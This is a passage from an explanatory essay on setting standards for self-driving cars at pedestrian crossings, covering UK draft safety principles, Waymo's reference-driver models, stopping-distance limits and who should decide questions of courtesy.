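Cecchini and colleagues describe a related "hybrid" approach, which combines the intuitions of ordinary people, the judgement of ethicists and policymakers, and the practical knowledge of engineers and drivers. The agreement they found among ethicists of different schools would make this easier. But someone still has to decide what happens when the public and the experts disagree.

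One solution is for the public to set limits and for experts to determine what a car must do to stay within them. The consultancy Reed Mobility surveyed more than 2,000 people and held two workshops to find "ethical red lines" for self-driving vehicles, according to the Rees Jeffreys Road Fund. The public might insist, for example, that cars never intimidate people into waiting at a crossing, and engineers would work out the speeds and distances this requires.

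Experts can also inform the public before asking for its opinion. In the British workshops, participants asked experts questions and sorted road scenarios before discussing whether "careful and competent" driving was a reasonable benchmark for AVs, and their answers changed considerably.

| Is it a reasonable benchmark? | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
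| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Deliberation seems to have helped undecided participants make up their minds, but the organisers also influenced what they decided. Some participants first took "careful and competent" driving to mean average driving. A chart then showed it as a "golden standard" above the average driver, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. No second group received a more neutral explanation, so we can't tell how much of the rise in acceptance came from reflection and how much from the chart.

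### The careful and competent driver

British law judges AVs by a safety standard that doesn't depend on whether people like a particular drive. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, in its section *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to publish principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. These must aim to make AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), careful and competent driving is also the legal benchmark for human drivers. That benchmark describes how people ought to drive, so a common habit doesn't necessarily meet it.

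The principles are still a draft. The government published them on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) and took comments until 9 September. It plans to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The transport technology association ITS UK supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

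The draft sets the standard at the safety level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. The Department for Transport argues that a higher standard would be hard to define and would delay the benefits of AVs. It also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met one.

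Four of the ten draft principles bear directly on the crossing:

- AVs should follow traffic law and the Highway Code.
- They should behave predictably.
- They should improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.
- They should interact safely with all road users, which includes being considerate around pedestrians.

The Highway Code only advises human drivers to give way to someone waiting at a zebra crossing. If the final principles hold AVs to that advice as well as to the law, an AV would have to stop where a human driver may legally drive on.

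The draft is less clear about unequal courtesy. It prohibits a disproportionate increase in risk, but a pedestrian who waits 32% longer at the kerb loses time and isn't necessarily in more danger, though Kahn and colleagues suggest that longer waits could encourage people to take risks when crossing. Under another principle, data from human drivers should come from people who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. That would exclude drunk drivers, but not a sober driver who legally extends a courtesy to some pedestrians and withholds it from others. The draft would close this gap only if considerate driving meant being equally considerate to everyone.

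The standard also relies on human judgement. The government derived the behaviours in the draft partly from public comments and the workshops, and British officials have adapted driving examiners' framework to assess AVs. People's opinions therefore help define good driving in advance. Trained assessors then apply that definition to each car, so passengers' enjoyment of a ride isn't grounds for a pass.

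### Waymo's reference driver

A reference-driver model replaces the assessor with a simulated person. Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the conflict. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared NIEON with Waymo's system in reconstructions of fatal crashes. In 16 conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury and NIEON removed 84%.

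In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor called ReD, short for Reference Driver. NIEON mainly predicts when a person would react, while ReD also predicts what they would do. It needs no human annotations, so Waymo could potentially run it on thousands of scenarios. The research behind it, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describes a cycle that repeats many times during a conflict:

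1. The model estimates where the other vehicle is from how large it looks and how fast it seems to grow. Like a person, it misses slow changes at a distance.
2. It predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that obey traffic norms until the vehicle breaks one.
3. It adds up "surprise", a measure of how badly its current plan fits what is happening.
4. When the total passes a threshold, it looks for a new plan. The best plan avoids a collision or makes it less severe, and also keeps a safe margin, stays in the lane, holds the desired speed and avoids harsh braking or steering.

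This gives engineers a repeatable way to judge whether a good driver could have avoided a crash, which raters find difficult. Raters often don't know how long a person needs to react, and the workshop participants tended to assume that a careful and competent driver would have avoided every incident.

But the is-ought gap applies here too. Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand until it reproduced how people behaved in two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third. The model therefore describes how people react, and we need a separate argument to show that their reactions are good enough to serve as a standard. That argument is fairly easy to make for emergency braking, because nearly everyone agrees on the goal, but much harder for courtesy.

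All three of those conflicts were with other vehicles, not pedestrians: a car that braked ahead, one that came across from the opposite lane and one that failed to give way. The researchers also programmed only the norms that each scenario needed, such as staying in lane. To use the model at the crossing, they would have to program in whether a waiting pedestrian normally stays put or goes first, which is the point in dispute. Since nobody gets hurt when a car drives past someone at the kerb, a measure of injury risk would be the same for that car as for one that stopped.

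### What to fix before anyone rates a drive

Engineers should fix the limits on harm first, much as a rulebook puts collisions at the top. One possible limit is that the car must always be able to stop before the crossing if the pedestrian steps out. With half a second to react and braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier example, the highest permitted speed v in metres per second at a distance of d metres satisfies

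0.5v + v²/14 = d

| Distance to the crossing | Highest speed |
|---|---|
| 15 m | 41 km/h |
| 10 m | 32 km/h |
| 5 m | 20 km/h |
| 2 m | 10 km/h |

A car that obeyed this limit all the way to the crossing would have to stop or creep forward, so the strictest safety rule leaves no separate decision about courtesy. A looser rule could let the car continue if it would clear the crossing before the pedestrian could reach its lane. That depends on how fast someone might step out, and a child may run. Regulators should decide how much of this risk to accept, because raters' approval doesn't reduce it.

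The other decisions can then be divided up.

| Decision at the crossing | Who or what should settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether to stop when the law requires it | The law |
| Whether skin colour or gender can affect the car's decision | A fixed rule that they can't |
| Whether to stop or slow down when the law allows both | Public authorities, with ratings from pedestrians and passengers as evidence |
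| How early and how gently to brake | Ratings, within the safety limit |
| How long to wait for someone who doesn't move | Ratings, with a minimum wait that allows for people who need more time |

Ratings can still be useful, as the example of braking shows. Pedestrians and passengers disagreed about braking in the Spanish crosswalk experiment, but even the harder braking was far below the 7 m/s² of an emergency stop. Engineers could therefore use the ratings to look for a compromise without putting anyone in danger.

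The minimum wait has to come first because a majority can easily be wrong about it. Most raters walk at an ordinary pace and may think three seconds is plenty, but someone with a walking frame may need that long just to make sure the car has stopped.
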